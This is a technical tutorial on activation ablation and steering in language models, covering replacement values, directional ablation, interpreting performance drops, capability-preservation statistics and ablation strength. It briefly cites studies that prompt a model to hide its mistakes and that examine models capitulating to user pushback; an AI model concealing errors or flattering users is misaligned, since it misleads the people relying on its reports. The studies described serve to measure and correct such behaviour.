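# Checking activation-ablation experiments in language models: preserved capabilities, layers, strength and tasks

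## What activation ablation is, and why a drop in performance is ambiguous

Activation ablation is a method for finding out what the internal parts of a language model do. An experimenter removes or overwrites some of the numbers the model computes while processing a text, then compares the model's behaviour with and without the change. If the model can no longer add two-digit numbers after a part is ablated, this is some evidence that the part is used for addition.

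Activation ablation resembles lesion studies in neuroscience, in which researchers infer a brain region's function from the abilities lost when it is damaged. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, describe how early researchers disabled units of neural networks at random and found that performance declined gradually instead of collapsing. Others disabled chosen units to test a hypothesis about their role. In both cases, a network spreads each concept over many units, and each unit takes part in many concepts, so damage in one place also disturbs functions the researchers did not mean to affect. A drop in performance after an ablation, or the absence of one, therefore has several possible explanations.

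### The parts of a language model

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a long vector of numbers, called the residual stream, for each token position. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes the residual stream as a shared memory that every layer reads from and adds to. At the first layer, the vector holds little beyond the identity of the current token. The model computes the probabilities of the next token from the vector's value at the last layer. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a fairly small open model, has 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 numbers. An activation is any intermediate number that a model computes, either in the residual stream or inside a layer.

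Each layer has two parts. An attention block moves information between token positions, and consists of several attention heads that work side by side. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) transforms the vector at each position separately, and its thousands of internal units are its neurons. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, write the step from one layer to the next as

z_l = z_(l−1) + a_l + m_l

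where z_l is the residual stream after layer l, a_l the output of the attention block and m_l the output of the MLP. The plus signs matter for ablation. Whatever a layer adds stays available to all later layers, so an experimenter who deletes one term may disturb everything downstream, and a later term can also make up for the missing one.

The choice of unit greatly changes the scale of the experiment. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) compares five models that have 234 to 1,188 heads and MLP blocks, but 229,376 to 350,208 MLP neurons.

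Many experiments target directions rather than heads or neurons. A direction is a vector v of length one in the same space as the residual stream, and the dot product h·v measures how far an activation h extends along it. Directions often come from a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts some property of the text, such as whether the subject is plural, from a weighted sum of the activations. The weights define the direction. Directions can also come from a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary, in which each feature has its own direction.

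A successful probe shows that information is present in a model's activations, but not that the model uses it. Millière and Buckner compare this to throwing block letters into a pond. A good enough instrument might recover the word from the ripples, but nobody would conclude that the pond represents the word. Ablation is the usual next step because it changes the activations instead of only reading them.

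### What to remove and what to put in its place

An experimenter can ablate a whole component (an attention head, an MLP block or an entire layer), a set of neurons, one direction, a subspace of several directions, or a single sparse-autoencoder feature. To ablate a component or a neuron, the experimenter has to choose values to replace its activations, because later computations still take them as input.

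| Ablation | Replacement value |
|---|---|
| Zero | Zero |
| Mean | The part's average activation over a set of reference texts |
| Resample | The part's activation on another input |
| Optimal | The constant that does the least harm to the model's predictions, which the experimenter finds by numerical search |

These methods remove different things. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) splits a head's output into its average and its variation around the average. Zero ablation deletes both, while mean ablation deletes only the variation. If a neuron averages 4.0 and has a value of 4.5 on the current text, zero ablation changes it by 4.5 and mean ablation by 0.5. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) prefers mean and resample ablation because zero is an arbitrary point that the model may never come near, whereas the other two keep whatever is constant across the reference texts,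 such as generic grammar processing, and delete what varies. However, a mean taken over texts from one task also keeps anything the component does identically on all of them.

No replacement value is the least damaging in every case. In image-recognition networks, *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) found that replacing activations with zero did less damage than replacing them with their average. *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (2024) adds another option, the value around which a neuron's activations most often cluster.

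An ablation can also be applied in the wrong place without any visible sign. GPT-2 joins the outputs of its attention heads and then multiplies them by a matrix that mixes them. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, audited existing code that zeroed a head-sized slice after this mixing, which removes part of every head's output instead of the whole output of one head. Across the 144 heads of GPT-2 small, the effects measured with this code were almost uncorrelated with those from a correct ablation (r = 0.057), and the two methods' lists of the five most important heads did not overlap.

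### Directional ablation and steering

To ablate a direction, the experimenter subtracts the part of the activation that lies along it:

h′ = h − α(h·v)v

With α = 1 the removal is complete. Let h = (2, 1, 3) and v = (0.6, 0.8, 0), which has length one because 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. Then h·v = 1.2 + 0.8 = 2, the part along v is 2 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (1.2, 1.6, 0), and

h′ = (2, 1, 3) − (1.2, 1.6, 0) = (0.8, −0.6, 3)

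The new vector has no component along v, since 0.48 − 0.48 = 0, and its third number is unchanged because v is zero there. With α = 0.5 the result is (1.4, 0.2, 3), which keeps half of the original component along v. With α = 2 it is (−0.4, −2.2, 3), which keeps the size of that component but reverses its sign. Doubling the length of v would make the subtracted part four times too large.

Removing a subspace means subtracting one such term for each of several mutually perpendicular directions. For a sparse-autoencoder feature, the experimenter usually subtracts the feature's direction multiplied by the current activity the autoencoder computes for it. The directional ablation above is a zero ablation because it sets the amount along v to zero. The mean version sets that amount to its average instead.

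Steering adds a fixed multiple of the direction:

h′ = h + αv

With the same h and v and α = 2, steering gives (3.2, 2.6, 3), and the amount along v rises from 2 to 4. The two operations differ most when the activation has no component along v. For h = (4, −3, 1), the dot product with v is zero, so ablation changes nothing, while steering moves the vector as far as before. In ablation, α is the fraction of the component along v that is removed, whereas in steering it is the amount added, in the units of the activations. A strength from a steering study therefore has no direct equivalent in an ablation study. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, treats steering as a trade-off between changing the target behaviour and the damage this may do to unrelated capabilities. Ablation carries the same risk, so its experiments should also measure both.

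Jalal-Kamali (2026), in *From Behavior to Mechanism*, used a probe, steering and ablation to study one behaviour. Given 100 mildly awkward requests, Llama 3.3 70B asked a clarifying question in response to 42 and answered the other 58. A probe on the residual stream, read before the first word of the response, distinguished the two groups with a balanced accuracy of up to 0.87, where guessing gives 0.5. Jalal-Kamali used the difference between the two groups' average activations as the direction for steering and ablation. Steering along it at layer 40, with α between −12 and +12, moved the rate of clarifying questions on 50 test requests from 0% to 86%, compared with 40% without steering. A typical residual-stream vector at that layer has a length of about 12, so these are large pushes. Ablating the direction at all 80 layers cut the number of clarifying questions from 21 to 9 out of 50,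 and from 23 to 5 after swapping the two halves of the data. Ablating a random direction instead left 19 and 23.

Steering here shows that the direction is enough to produce the behaviour, and ablation tests whether the behaviour needs it. The behaviour mostly does need it, though the model still asked some clarifying questions after the ablation. The ablation ran at every layer because a later layer can write the deleted component back.

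### What a drop can mean

Suppose accuracy on the target task, the one the ablated part is supposed to serve, falls from 80% to 50%. The experimenter hopes this means the part carried something needed for the task.

The ablation may also have damaged the model in general. Li and Subramani point out that a component can be critical for one task only because it is critical for every task, in which case we learn little from the drop about how the model does this one. *Thought Anchors* (2025) ablated attention heads in a model that solved 64.1% of a set of mathematics problems. Removing 512 heads predicted to be important for reasoning lowered accuracy to 28%, but removing 512 other heads lowered it to 37%. About three quarters of the drop (27 of 36 points) therefore came simply from removing that many heads.

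General damage can also look like a very precise result. In *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (2026), ablating a single head lowered one model's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 60.4% to 2.6%, and a second model's from 68.8% to 1.4%. But in the second model, ablating one of three randomly chosen early heads also lowered the score by 45 points. The study also did not establish whether the models had lost the ability to reason or only the ability to produce a readable answer, and it rightly draws no conclusion from the numbers.

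The remaining possibility is that the model lost little information and the replacement value itself caused the errors. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, separate two ways in which an ablation lowers performance. Deletion removes information that later layers would have used, while what they call spoofing inserts false information. Under spoofing, the later layers either process the input as if it were a different one, or receive a combination of signals that never occurred in training and produce incoherent results. Only the effect of deletion is evidence of what the ablated part was for. In their measurements on one GPT-2 task, spoofing accounts for most of the loss under zero ablation.

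### What the absence of a drop can mean

If accuracy stays at 80%, the natural conclusion is that the task does not need the target. Here too there are rivals.

The ablation may have failed to remove the target. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) gives an example in which a model stores a yes-or-no fact y twice, as h = (y, y), and a probe happens to read the first copy. Projecting out the probe's direction gives h′ = (0, y). The old probe now fails, but a new probe can read the fact from the second number without loss. If the later layers use the second copy, performance does not change and the experimenter wrongly concludes that the model was not using the fact. If the later layers use the first copy, performance collapses even though the activations still contain the fact. That drop shows that the model is fragile to the loss of one coordinate, which is a weaker finding than that it cannot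 do the task without the information.

Other parts of the model may compensate for the ablated one. McGrath and colleagues studied a 7-billion-parameter model on factual prompts. When they replaced an attention layer's output with its output on other prompts, a later attention layer contributed more to the predicted word and made up part of the loss. They named this the Hydra effect. It appeared even though the model was trained without dropout, a technique that disables random units during training and would have been an obvious reason for a network to develop backups. As *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) notes, the importance that an ablation measures then reflects the network's self-repair as much as the part's role. The same paper constructs cases in which any one of several carriers of a piece of information is sufficient for the behaviour,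 so ablating them one at a time would show no effect.

Finally, the task may be unsuitable. The model may be able to answer the chosen questions without the target, either by a shortcut or because the questions never require it, even though the behaviour that the hypothesis concerns does depend on it. Accuracy may also be too low or too high to show an effect. GPT-2 small got 0.0% of Huang's arithmetic problems right, so no ablation could lower its score. It got 99.5% of a copying task right, and when accuracy is that high, the probability of the correct word can fall from 0.9 to 0.5 without changing any answer, as long as no other word becomes more probable. Huang therefore measured the log-probability of the correct answer, which still changes in both situations.

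Huang writes that neither outcome is "self-certifying". Each competing interpretation predicts something the original experiment did not measure, so each has its own check.

| Result | Two readings that fit it | Check that separates them |
|---|---|---|
| Drop | The task needs the target, or the ablation damaged the model in general | Tests of unrelated capabilities; control ablations of equal strength; at best a double dissociation, in which one ablation harms task A more than B and another harms B more than A |
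| Drop | The task needs the target, or the activations became unlike any the model normally produces | A second replacement value; the change in next-token probabilities on unrelated text |
| No drop | The task does not need the target, or the ablation did not remove it | The refit check: a new probe, trained on the ablated activations |
| No drop | The task does not need the target, or other parts compensated | Ablation of several parts, or of a run of consecutive layers, together |
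| No drop | The model makes no use of the target, or only this task can do without it | A second task that cannot be solved without the target; log-probabilities where accuracy is near its floor or ceiling |

As one form of control, *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026), a study of models that give in when a user pushes back, also ablated a direction that had failed the study's own validation. If the model's behaviour had changed, the ablation procedure itself would have been disturbing the model.

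### Putting drops on one scale

Most of these checks compare a drop on one test with a drop on another, and raw accuracy is a poor unit for that. On a four-option test a model that knows nothing still scores about 25%. On a test with free answers it scores about zero. The chance-adjusted drop corrects for this by dividing the accuracy lost by the accuracy that the unablated model had above guessing:

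chance-adjusted drop = (A₀ − A₁) / (A₀ − c)

where A₀ is accuracy before the ablation, A₁ accuracy after it, and c the accuracy of a random guesser. If a four-option test falls from 85% to 80%, the model has lost 5 of the 60 points it had above chance, or 8.3%. If a free-answer test falls from 60% to 55%, it has lost 5 of 60 points again, the same share. Dividing by the raw baseline would have given 5.9% for the first and 8.3% for the second, and suggested a difference where there is none.

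Benchmarks use the same correction for single scores. *AusClinBench* (2026), a test of models on Australian clinical policy, reports (correct − chance)/(1 − chance), with chance at 1/2 for a yes-or-no field, 1/N for a choice among N options and 0 for free text. On that scale, the score on the four-option test above falls from 0.80 to 0.733, again a loss of 8.3%. *MuseBench* (2026), a test of how models understand audiovisual art, has questions with different numbers of options, so it corrects the score for each question and then averages the results. An experimenter using such a test should compute the drop from those averages.

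The chance-adjusted drop is unreliable when the baseline is close to chance. One of Li and Subramani's models, Gemma 2 2B Instruct, scored 57% on true-or-false logic problems, 7 points above guessing. A fall of 5 points would be a chance-adjusted drop of 71%, but their evaluation sets have 200 questions, so the standard error of a single accuracy figure is about 3.5 points. A drop above 100% means that the model scored below chance. If accuracy on the four-option test fell from 85% to 5%, the drop would be 80/60, or 133%. A model that had only lost its knowledge would still guess right a quarter of the time, so a score of 5% suggests that it has stopped giving usable answers.

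## Testing whether unrelated capabilities survive

Claiming that one part of a model serves only one task implies that ablating it will leave other tasks intact. For example, an experimenter who calls an attention head an addition head because ablating it breaks addition is predicting that the model can still recall facts, translate and write a readable answer without it. The experimenter should test those predictions, and should choose the tests and the capability budget (the largest loss on each test that still counts as preservation) before running the ablation. Otherwise it is too easy to keep only the tests that came out well.

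### Choosing the capabilities to protect

The most useful capabilities to test are usually those closest to the one the ablation targets. To answer an addition problem, for example, a model must also read the digits, follow the instruction and write a number where the scoring program expects it. If the ablation breaks one of these abilities, addition fails too, even if the ablated head has nothing to do with adding. Whether subtraction should survive depends on whether the hypothesis is about addition alone or arithmetic in general, which the experimenter must decide in advance. Testing distant capabilities, such as knowledge of history, mainly detects severe damage.

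Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering*, give an example of damage close to the target that a general-knowledge test would have missed. They studied prompts that include a document contradicting what the model learned in training, and changed sparse-autoencoder features to make the model follow the document. One of the methods they compared, SPARE, removes some features and adds others, so it is partly an ablation. On Gemma 2 9B, SPARE lowered accuracy on MMLU, a four-option test of school and professional knowledge, only from 69.6% to 68.9%. But on questions where the document and the model's memory agreed, accuracy fell from 100% to 77%.

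Steering can also change behaviours that have little to do with its target. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) listed 67 behaviours, such as empathy, thoroughness and the use of analogies. They steered three open models towards one behaviour at a time, and another language model scored every output on all 67, mostly on a scale from 1 to 4. To calculate the effect for each pair of behaviours, they fitted a line through the scores at five steering strengths and multiplied its slope by the width of the range of strengths. For example, a slope of 2 points per unit of strength, over a range from −0.06 to +0.06, gives an effect of 0.24 points.

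The result is a cross-effect matrix, with a row for each steered behaviour and a column for each measured one. Between 33% and 50% of the pairs showed a significant effect, or roughly 22 to 33 side effects per steered behaviour. The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points, while random directions moved the scores by only about 0.007 in a small control. A single pattern accounts for about 64% of the variance in the matrix. Steering made the answers more elaborate or more terse, and many scores changed along with this. Response length alone explains at most 19% of the measured effects, so word counts can't replace the scores.

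The matrix can help an experimenter with time for only a few tests choose which to run. The size of a side effect depended much more on the behaviour measured (34% to 49% of the variance) than on the behaviour steered (5% to 15%). Some behaviours are easy to disturb, so it makes sense to include them in every experiment. The similarity between two steering directions is a poor guide, since it explains at most 23% of the variance. It also cannot correctly predict both effects when two behaviours affect each other in opposite ways. On Gemma 3 4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough.

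The study measured behaviours rather than abilities, and a language model scored them. When a human rated 15 of the behaviours, the ratings met the study's criterion for agreement on only four. The overall frequency of side effects is therefore more trustworthy than any single cell. The same design works for ablation, with a row for each ablated part, a column for each capability, and the drop in that capability in each cell instead of the slope.

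### From cheap measures to demanding ones

The cheapest check needs no questions or answers. The experimenter runs the model over the same ordinary text with and without the ablation, and compares the next-token probabilities at every position. Next-token agreement is the share of positions at which both runs give the highest probability to the same token. KL divergence compares the whole distributions:

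KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) ln(P(x) / Q(x))

where P(x) is the probability of token x without the ablation, Q(x) is its probability with the ablation, and the sum runs over all tokens. It is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The average over unrelated text is the off-target KL.

Top-token agreement and KL divergence can give different pictures of an ablation's effect. Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, and the ablation changes these to 0.50, 0.40 and 0.10. The top token stays the same, so agreement is perfect, but the KL divergence is 0.6 ln 1.2 + 0.3 ln 0.75 = 0.023. If the probabilities instead go from 0.45, 0.44 and 0.11 to 0.44, 0.45 and 0.11, the top token changes although the KL divergence is only 0.0002. KL divergence is the better measure of how much the ablation changed the model, while agreement is easier to interpret.

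Neither measure shows whether the change made the model worse. Both are also computed on existing text, so the model never has to continue from its own mistakes. Suppose agreement is 99% and the disagreements are independent. If the model always picks the most probable token, a 300-token answer has only a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of coming out unchanged. A changed answer may be just as good, but the experimenter has to read or score it to find out.

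Perplexity comes from the same runs but depends only on the probability of the token that actually follows in the text. It is the exponential of the average negative log-probability of those tokens. A perplexity of 10 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. A rise in perplexity means predictions got worse on average, whereas KL divergence measures only how much they changed. However, better predictions in one place can cancel worse ones elsewhere. Perplexity is also insensitive to rare but important tokens. Suppose 1% of the tokens in a text are names and dates, and the ablation cuts their probability from 0.5 to 0.05. The average negative log-probability rises by 0.01 × ln 10 = 0.023, so perplexity rises by only 2.3%, although the model has lost most of those facts.

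Perplexity can also be used to check what the altered model writes. Ong and colleagues measured the perplexity of the steered outputs under the unsteered model, and calibrated the steering strength so that it rose by no more than 20%. They also required a minimum share of unique content, which is useful because repetitive text is easy to predict and so has low perplexity. All but a few of the steered behaviours in their matrix stayed within these limits, but side effects were still common, so readable text is necessary but doesn't rule out side effects.

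Multiple-choice tests measure knowledge directly and still take little compute because the model does not have to generate text. The scoring program usually picks the candidate answer with the highest probability. A model that would have generated gibberish therefore still gets the point if the correct letter is more probable than the others.

Tests with generated answers are more demanding, since the model must produce a whole solution and a single slip can spoil it. Zhang and colleagues ran both kinds of test. With features selected on another dataset, SPARE again lowered Gemma 2 9B's MMLU accuracy by 0.7 points, but its accuracy on the school mathematics problems of GSM8K fell from 62.6% to 53.0%. The chance-adjusted drops are 1.5% and 15.4%. Their own method, which adds a few selected features and removes none, also harmed GSM8K performance more than MMLU performance. In one setting,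 it left Llama 3 8B at 64.1% on MMLU but cut its GSM8K score from 38.2% to 33.0%. For generated answers, the experimenter should count unreadable answers separately from wrong ones.

An answer can contain the right number and still be badly written or never end. A language model can grade fluency, though not very precisely. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used graders that had been tested against human ratings in an earlier study. In that study, the fluency grader's scores correlated with human ratings at 0.58, and the human raters' scores correlated with one another at 0.57. The grader therefore agreed with people about as well as they agreed with one another, which was not closely. The paper's fluency test also limited answers to 128 tokens, which is too short to show whether a long answer would have ended.

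Length and repetition are easy to count without a grader. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) steered Llama 3.3 70B towards compassion by adding the same vector at every token (uniform steering). At twice their chosen strength, the average response grew from about 360 tokens to about 1,000. The limit was 1,024, so most responses must have reached it or come close. They also counted how often a response reused sentences and four-word sequences from earlier turns. Because these rates rise in any long conversation, they compared them with the unsteered model's rates. Uniform steering produced the most repetition, and in the compassion conversations its coherence declined over ten turns, which a test with a single question and answer would have missed.

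Safety behaviour needs its own tests because it can shift while knowledge scores hold.

### Where and how the intervention acts

A capability score is valid only for the token positions where the intervention ran. Zhang and colleagues used KPI, their own method, to change the activations at the last token of the prompt, then repeated the MMLU test with the same change at every token.

| Model and method | MMLU, unsteered | Steered at last prompt token | Steered at all tokens |
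|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, SPARE | 64.1% | 64.2% | 24.2% |
| Llama 3 8B, KPI | 64.1% | 64.2% | 63.3% |
| Gemma 2 9B, SPARE | 69.6% | 68.9% | 23.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B, KPI | 69.6% | 69.6% | 67.1% |

Applying SPARE at all tokens reduced both models to the level of guessing, and they produced fragments of web addresses. KPI did much less damage, although with features selected on the other dataset it lowered Gemma 2 9B's score to 60.1%, a chance-adjusted drop of 21%. The same features had caused no drop when applied at the last prompt token.

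The capability tests must run the intervention at the same positions as the target experiment. For example, an experimenter might ablate a direction only while the model is writing its response, then test the model on MMLU by reading the probabilities of the answer letters at the last token of the prompt. The model hasn't written anything at that point, so the ablation never runs and the score stays the same regardless of whether MMLU performance depends on the direction. Running the test once with an extremely strong intervention exposes this error, because the score should collapse if the intervention is running.

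Restricting an intervention to certain token positions may also protect capabilities just by weakening it. Herbster and colleagues gave Llama 3.3 70B a system prompt that told it to hide its mistakes, then steered it towards honesty. Steering all tokens uniformly raised the honesty score from 24 to 75 out of 100, with a coherence score of 89. Steering only the response tokens gave slightly better coherence, 91, but an honesty score of only 38. A comparison of two interventions' side effects should also report how much each one changed the target behavior.

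The rule that sets the size of the change matters as well. Herbster and colleagues compared uniform steering with two rules that first measure how far a token's activation already extends along the direction. If ρ = h·v is below a threshold m, their mirror rule reflects the activation across the threshold:

h′ = h + 2α(m − ρ)v

Under the mirror rule with threshold m = 2 and α = 1, a token at ρ = 0.5 moves to 3.5, a token at 1.9 moves to 2.1, and a token at 3 stays at 3. The other rule moves every token below the threshold to one fixed target value. At the strengths chosen for the main comparison, uniform steering lowered the scores on MMLU and on two tests of open-ended answers, MT-Bench and AlpacaEval, while the mirror rule preserved all three scores best.

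The rule with a fixed target is the most relevant to ablation because, without its threshold, it would be a directional ablation with the target as the replacement value. It preserved capabilities in most settings but lost some when steering Llama towards honesty, because the activations on neutral prompts lay near or below the threshold and the rule moved them too. Directional ablation has no threshold, so it changes activations on ordinary text wherever their component along the direction differs from the replacement value. The experimenter should therefore measure this component, h·v, on unrelated text before ablating. If the values are large or far from the replacement value, the ablation is likely to damage unrelated capabilities.

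### Many measures in one comparison

The broadest comparison of side effects so far is SteerScope, the evaluation suite of Yang and colleagues. It covers 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning as baselines, on the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2. Each method is used to make the model bring a given concept into its answers, for up to 500 concepts. One of the 15 metrics scores how clearly the concept appears, from 0 to 2. Eleven measure side effects, and the other three concern transfer to other languages and dependence on training data.

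The eleven side effects include the relevance and fluency of answers, knowledge, mathematics, instruction following, social bias and refusals. For each one, Yang and colleagues divide the loss relative to the unsteered model by the length of the metric's scale, counting an improvement as a negative loss. They then average the eleven results with equal weight. For example, if fluency falls from 1.9 to 1.5 on its two-point scale, MMLU accuracy falls from 57% to 53%, and an error rate rises from 5% to 11%, the three scaled losses are 0.20, 0.04 and 0.06, and their average is 0.10.

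Any activation-steering method that expressed the concepts more strongly than a written instruction also had greater average side effects. The instruction was a short text, written by another language model and placed before the user's request. The strongest steering method, which learns how strongly to steer at each token, raised concept expression by 1.20 points on the smaller model and 1.30 on the larger one, with average side effects of 0.11 and 0.12. Yang and colleagues repeated the comparison with a million random weightings of the eleven metrics. In more than 99.8% of them, on both models, no other method beat the instruction on both concept expression and side effects. When the weightings favoured only a few metrics, the figure was 89% for the smaller model and 92% for the larger.

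Prompting cannot replace an ablation, because it does not remove anything from the model, but the relation between strength and damage does carry over to ablation. Within each adjustable method, side effects generally grew with the effect on the target, so an experimenter cannot combine a large effect measured at one strength with preserved capabilities measured at a lower one. Testing only in English may also understate the damage. On the smaller model, steering along a difference of averages raised concept expression by 0.31 points both in English and in four other languages, but relevance fell by 0.27 points in English and 0.61 in the other languages, and fluency fell by 0.26 and 0.58.

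SteerScope's average is useful for ranking methods but unsuitable as a capability budget. A fall of 30 points on MMLU alone adds only 0.027 to it. Dividing by the full scale also makes losses on multiple-choice tests look small. A model that falls from 57% to 25% on a four-option test, which is chance level, has lost all its measurable knowledge, yet its loss counts as 0.32 out of 1. Improvements on one metric also offset damage on another. The methods ranked differently on different metrics, especially on the smaller model. Each protected capability therefore needs its own budget and test.

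### Showing that a capability survived

A drop in accuracy that is not statistically significant does not show that a capability survived the ablation. The test may simply have too few questions to detect a real drop, and the fewer it has, the more likely it is to miss one. Suppose that out of 100 questions, 6 turn from right to wrong and 2 from wrong to right. Accuracy falls by 4 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −9.5 to +1.5 points. The drop is not significant, but the model may have lost more than 9 points.

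Ong and colleagues treat every pair of behaviours that fails their significance test as having no effect. They also calculated that the smallest effect their design could typically detect was 0.10 to 0.12 points, so readers can infer that any effect in those pairs is probably smaller than that.

A better standard requires positive evidence that the loss is small. The experimenter sets the largest acceptable loss in accuracy in advance and counts the capability as preserved only if the 95% interval for the change excludes losses that large or larger. Medical researchers call this non-inferiority testing and use it to show that a new treatment is not much worse than an old one.

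Both runs should use the same questions, so that each question serves as its own control. If w of n questions turn from right to wrong and r turn from wrong to right, then

change = (r − w) / n

standard error = √[((w + r)/n − change²) / n]

lower bound = change − 1.96 × standard error

Suppose a model scores 70% on a test of 1,500 questions. After the ablation, it gets 60 questions (4%) wrong that it had answered correctly, and 45 (3%) right that it had answered incorrectly. Its score changes by −15/1,500, or −1.0 points. The standard error is √[(0.07 − 0.0001)/1,500] = 0.0068, or 0.68 points, and the lower bound is −1.0 − 1.3 = −2.3 points. The ablation passes if the largest acceptable drop is 3 points and fails if it is 1 point. The upper bound is +0.3 points, so the drop is not statistically significant, and an experimenter relying on significance would have declared the capability intact.

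Pairing the questions makes a large difference, so it is important to save the model's answer to each one. An experimenter who kept only the two totals, 70% and 69%, would have to treat them as independent samples. The standard error would then be about 1.7 points and the lower bound −4.3, a larger drop than even the 3-point budget allows.

Setting the budget means judging how much damage would undermine the conclusion. If the target task fell by 40 points, a loss of 3 points on unrelated tasks hardly matters, but if it fell by 5, the same loss could account for much of the effect. When tests have different guessing rates, the budget should be a chance-adjusted drop, measured as a percentage of the unablated model's score above chance. In the example, the unablated model scored 45 points above chance on a four-option test, so the lower bound of −2.3 points corresponds to a loss of 5.2%.

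A strict budget needs many questions. If 7% of the answers flip between right and wrong with no net change, the lower bound is −1.96 × √(0.07/n), which reaches −1 point at n = 0.07 × (1.96/0.01)², or about 2,700 questions. But if the true change is zero, the observed change will be negative about half the time, and a test with 2,700 questions will then fail. An 80% chance of passing takes about twice as many questions.

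| Answers that flip between right and wrong | Questions for a 1-point budget, if the observed change is exactly zero | Questions for an 80% chance of passing, if the true change is zero |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 2,700 | 5,500 |
| 15% | 5,800 | 11,800 |
| 30% | 11,500 | 23,500 |

A 3-point budget requires one-ninth as many test problems as a 1-point budget. GSM8K has 1,319 test problems, so if 7% of answers flip between right and wrong with no net change, the smallest budget it can support is about 1.4 points. An experimenter who wants a 1-point budget has to find more problems or accept that the result will be inconclusive. The whole interval would have to lie below zero to show that the ablation did damage, so failing the test is not enough.

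The formula also assumes the questions are independent. Answers to questions about the same passage tend to flip together, which makes the calculated interval too narrow. Yang and colleagues dealt with a similar problem by resampling whole concepts 5,000 times, keeping each concept's steered and unsteered results paired. The same procedure works with passages or subjects.

When several capabilities are meant to survive, the experimenter should require every one of them to pass. This needs no statistical correction for running several tests, because the experimenter would wrongly conclude that everything survived only if every damaged capability passed its test. But the requirement also makes true preservation harder to show. If five independent tests each have an 80% chance of passing, the chance that all five pass is only 33%. If the experimenter tries many ablations and keeps one that passes,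 the chosen ablation should be retested on new questions, since some ablations will pass by luck.

### Answer flips that stable accuracy hides

The number of flips affects the width of the interval, and it also measures changes that cancel out in the accuracy score. Two ablations can both leave accuracy at exactly 70% on 1,500 questions, one because it changes no answers and the other because 225 answers turn wrong and 225 turn right. The second changes the result on 30% of the questions. Those changes count against the hypothesis that the ablated part has nothing to do with these questions, even though the score is the same.

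Flips in both directions can cancel out and hide the loss of a particular ability. Suppose 150 of the 1,500 questions are about geography, and the ablation lowers accuracy on them by 30 points, or 45 questions. A gain of 45 questions on the other 1,350, or about 3.3 points, would leave overall accuracy unchanged. The experimenter should therefore look at which questions flipped, and report results by subject where there are enough questions.

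Such gains may not be due to chance. In SteerScope, some weak interventions raised the smaller model's MMLU accuracy. When Yang and colleagues reversed the direction, the gains disappeared or became losses, which would be surprising if any small disturbance had the same effect. They suggest that the steered concept interacts with the ability being tested. An ablation might likewise improve some answers by removing a distraction and worsen others by removing something useful.

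Some flips mean little, however. If a model gives two answers probabilities of 0.41 and 0.40, almost any change can reverse their order. Generated answers also vary when the model samples tokens at random, so the runs with and without the ablation should both always take the most probable token. The experimenter can estimate how many flips are ordinary by counting those caused by a change that should not matter, such as rewording the instruction. If rewording flips 6% of the answers and the ablation flips 7%, the ablation has had little unusual effect.

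Counting every changed answer is also better than counting only changes between right and wrong. On a four-option test, a model can switch from one wrong answer to another, which the narrower count misses. If a model scores 40%, such switches can occur on the 60% of questions it got wrong. On hard tests, they can make up most of the ablation's effect.

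## Choosing the strength and confirming that the target is gone

An ablation that changes almost nothing will pass every capability test, so preserved capabilities mean little until the experimenter has shown that the ablation was strong enough to remove its target. Beyond a certain strength, however, the ablation stops removing information and starts inserting false information. Even at the right strength, removing a direction completely can leave the same information readable elsewhere in the activations.

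### What the experimenter can vary

A directional ablation has three settings: the fraction α of the component to remove, the number k of directions, and the replacement value. When the target is a set of neurons or attention heads, k is instead the number of ablated units.

Suppose an activation has a component of 6 along the direction v. The ablation leaves 6 × (1 − α):

| α | Component left | Effect |
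|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 | Removes half |
| 1 | 0 | Removes all of it |
| 2 | −6 | Reverses it |
| 3 | −12 | Reverses and doubles it |

Only values of α up to 1 test removal. Suppose v distinguishes plural subjects, with positive components, from singular ones, with negative components. At α = 1 the model gets no information about number from v, and if it has no other source it must guess between "is" and "are" and will be right about half the time. At α = 2 the component changes sign, so a plural subject looks like an equally clear singular one, and the model may choose the wrong verb nearly every time. The larger drop shows that the model responds to v, which steering would also have shown, but not how the model performs without v.

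Even α = 1 can be a strange input. If the component lies between 5 and 7 on all ordinary texts, a value of 0 is as far from the average as a value of 12. The mean version of the ablation avoids this:

h′ = h − α(h·v − μ)v

where μ is the average component over the reference texts. With μ = 6, a component of 7 becomes 6 at α = 1 and 5 at α = 2, so values above 1 still reverse something, namely the difference from the average.

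### Strength relative to the residual stream

The value of α does not show how much of the activation changed. For that, the experimenter compares the length of the change with the length of the original vector:

relative strength = ‖h′ − h‖ / ‖h‖

where ‖h‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared numbers in h. For directional ablation the length of the change is α|h·v|, and for steering it is |α|. If the residual-stream vector has a length of 100 and a component of 6 along v, removing that component is a change of 0.06, or 6%. If the vector's length is only 12, the same removal is a change of 50%. Steering with α = 6 would also change the two vectors by 6% and 50%.

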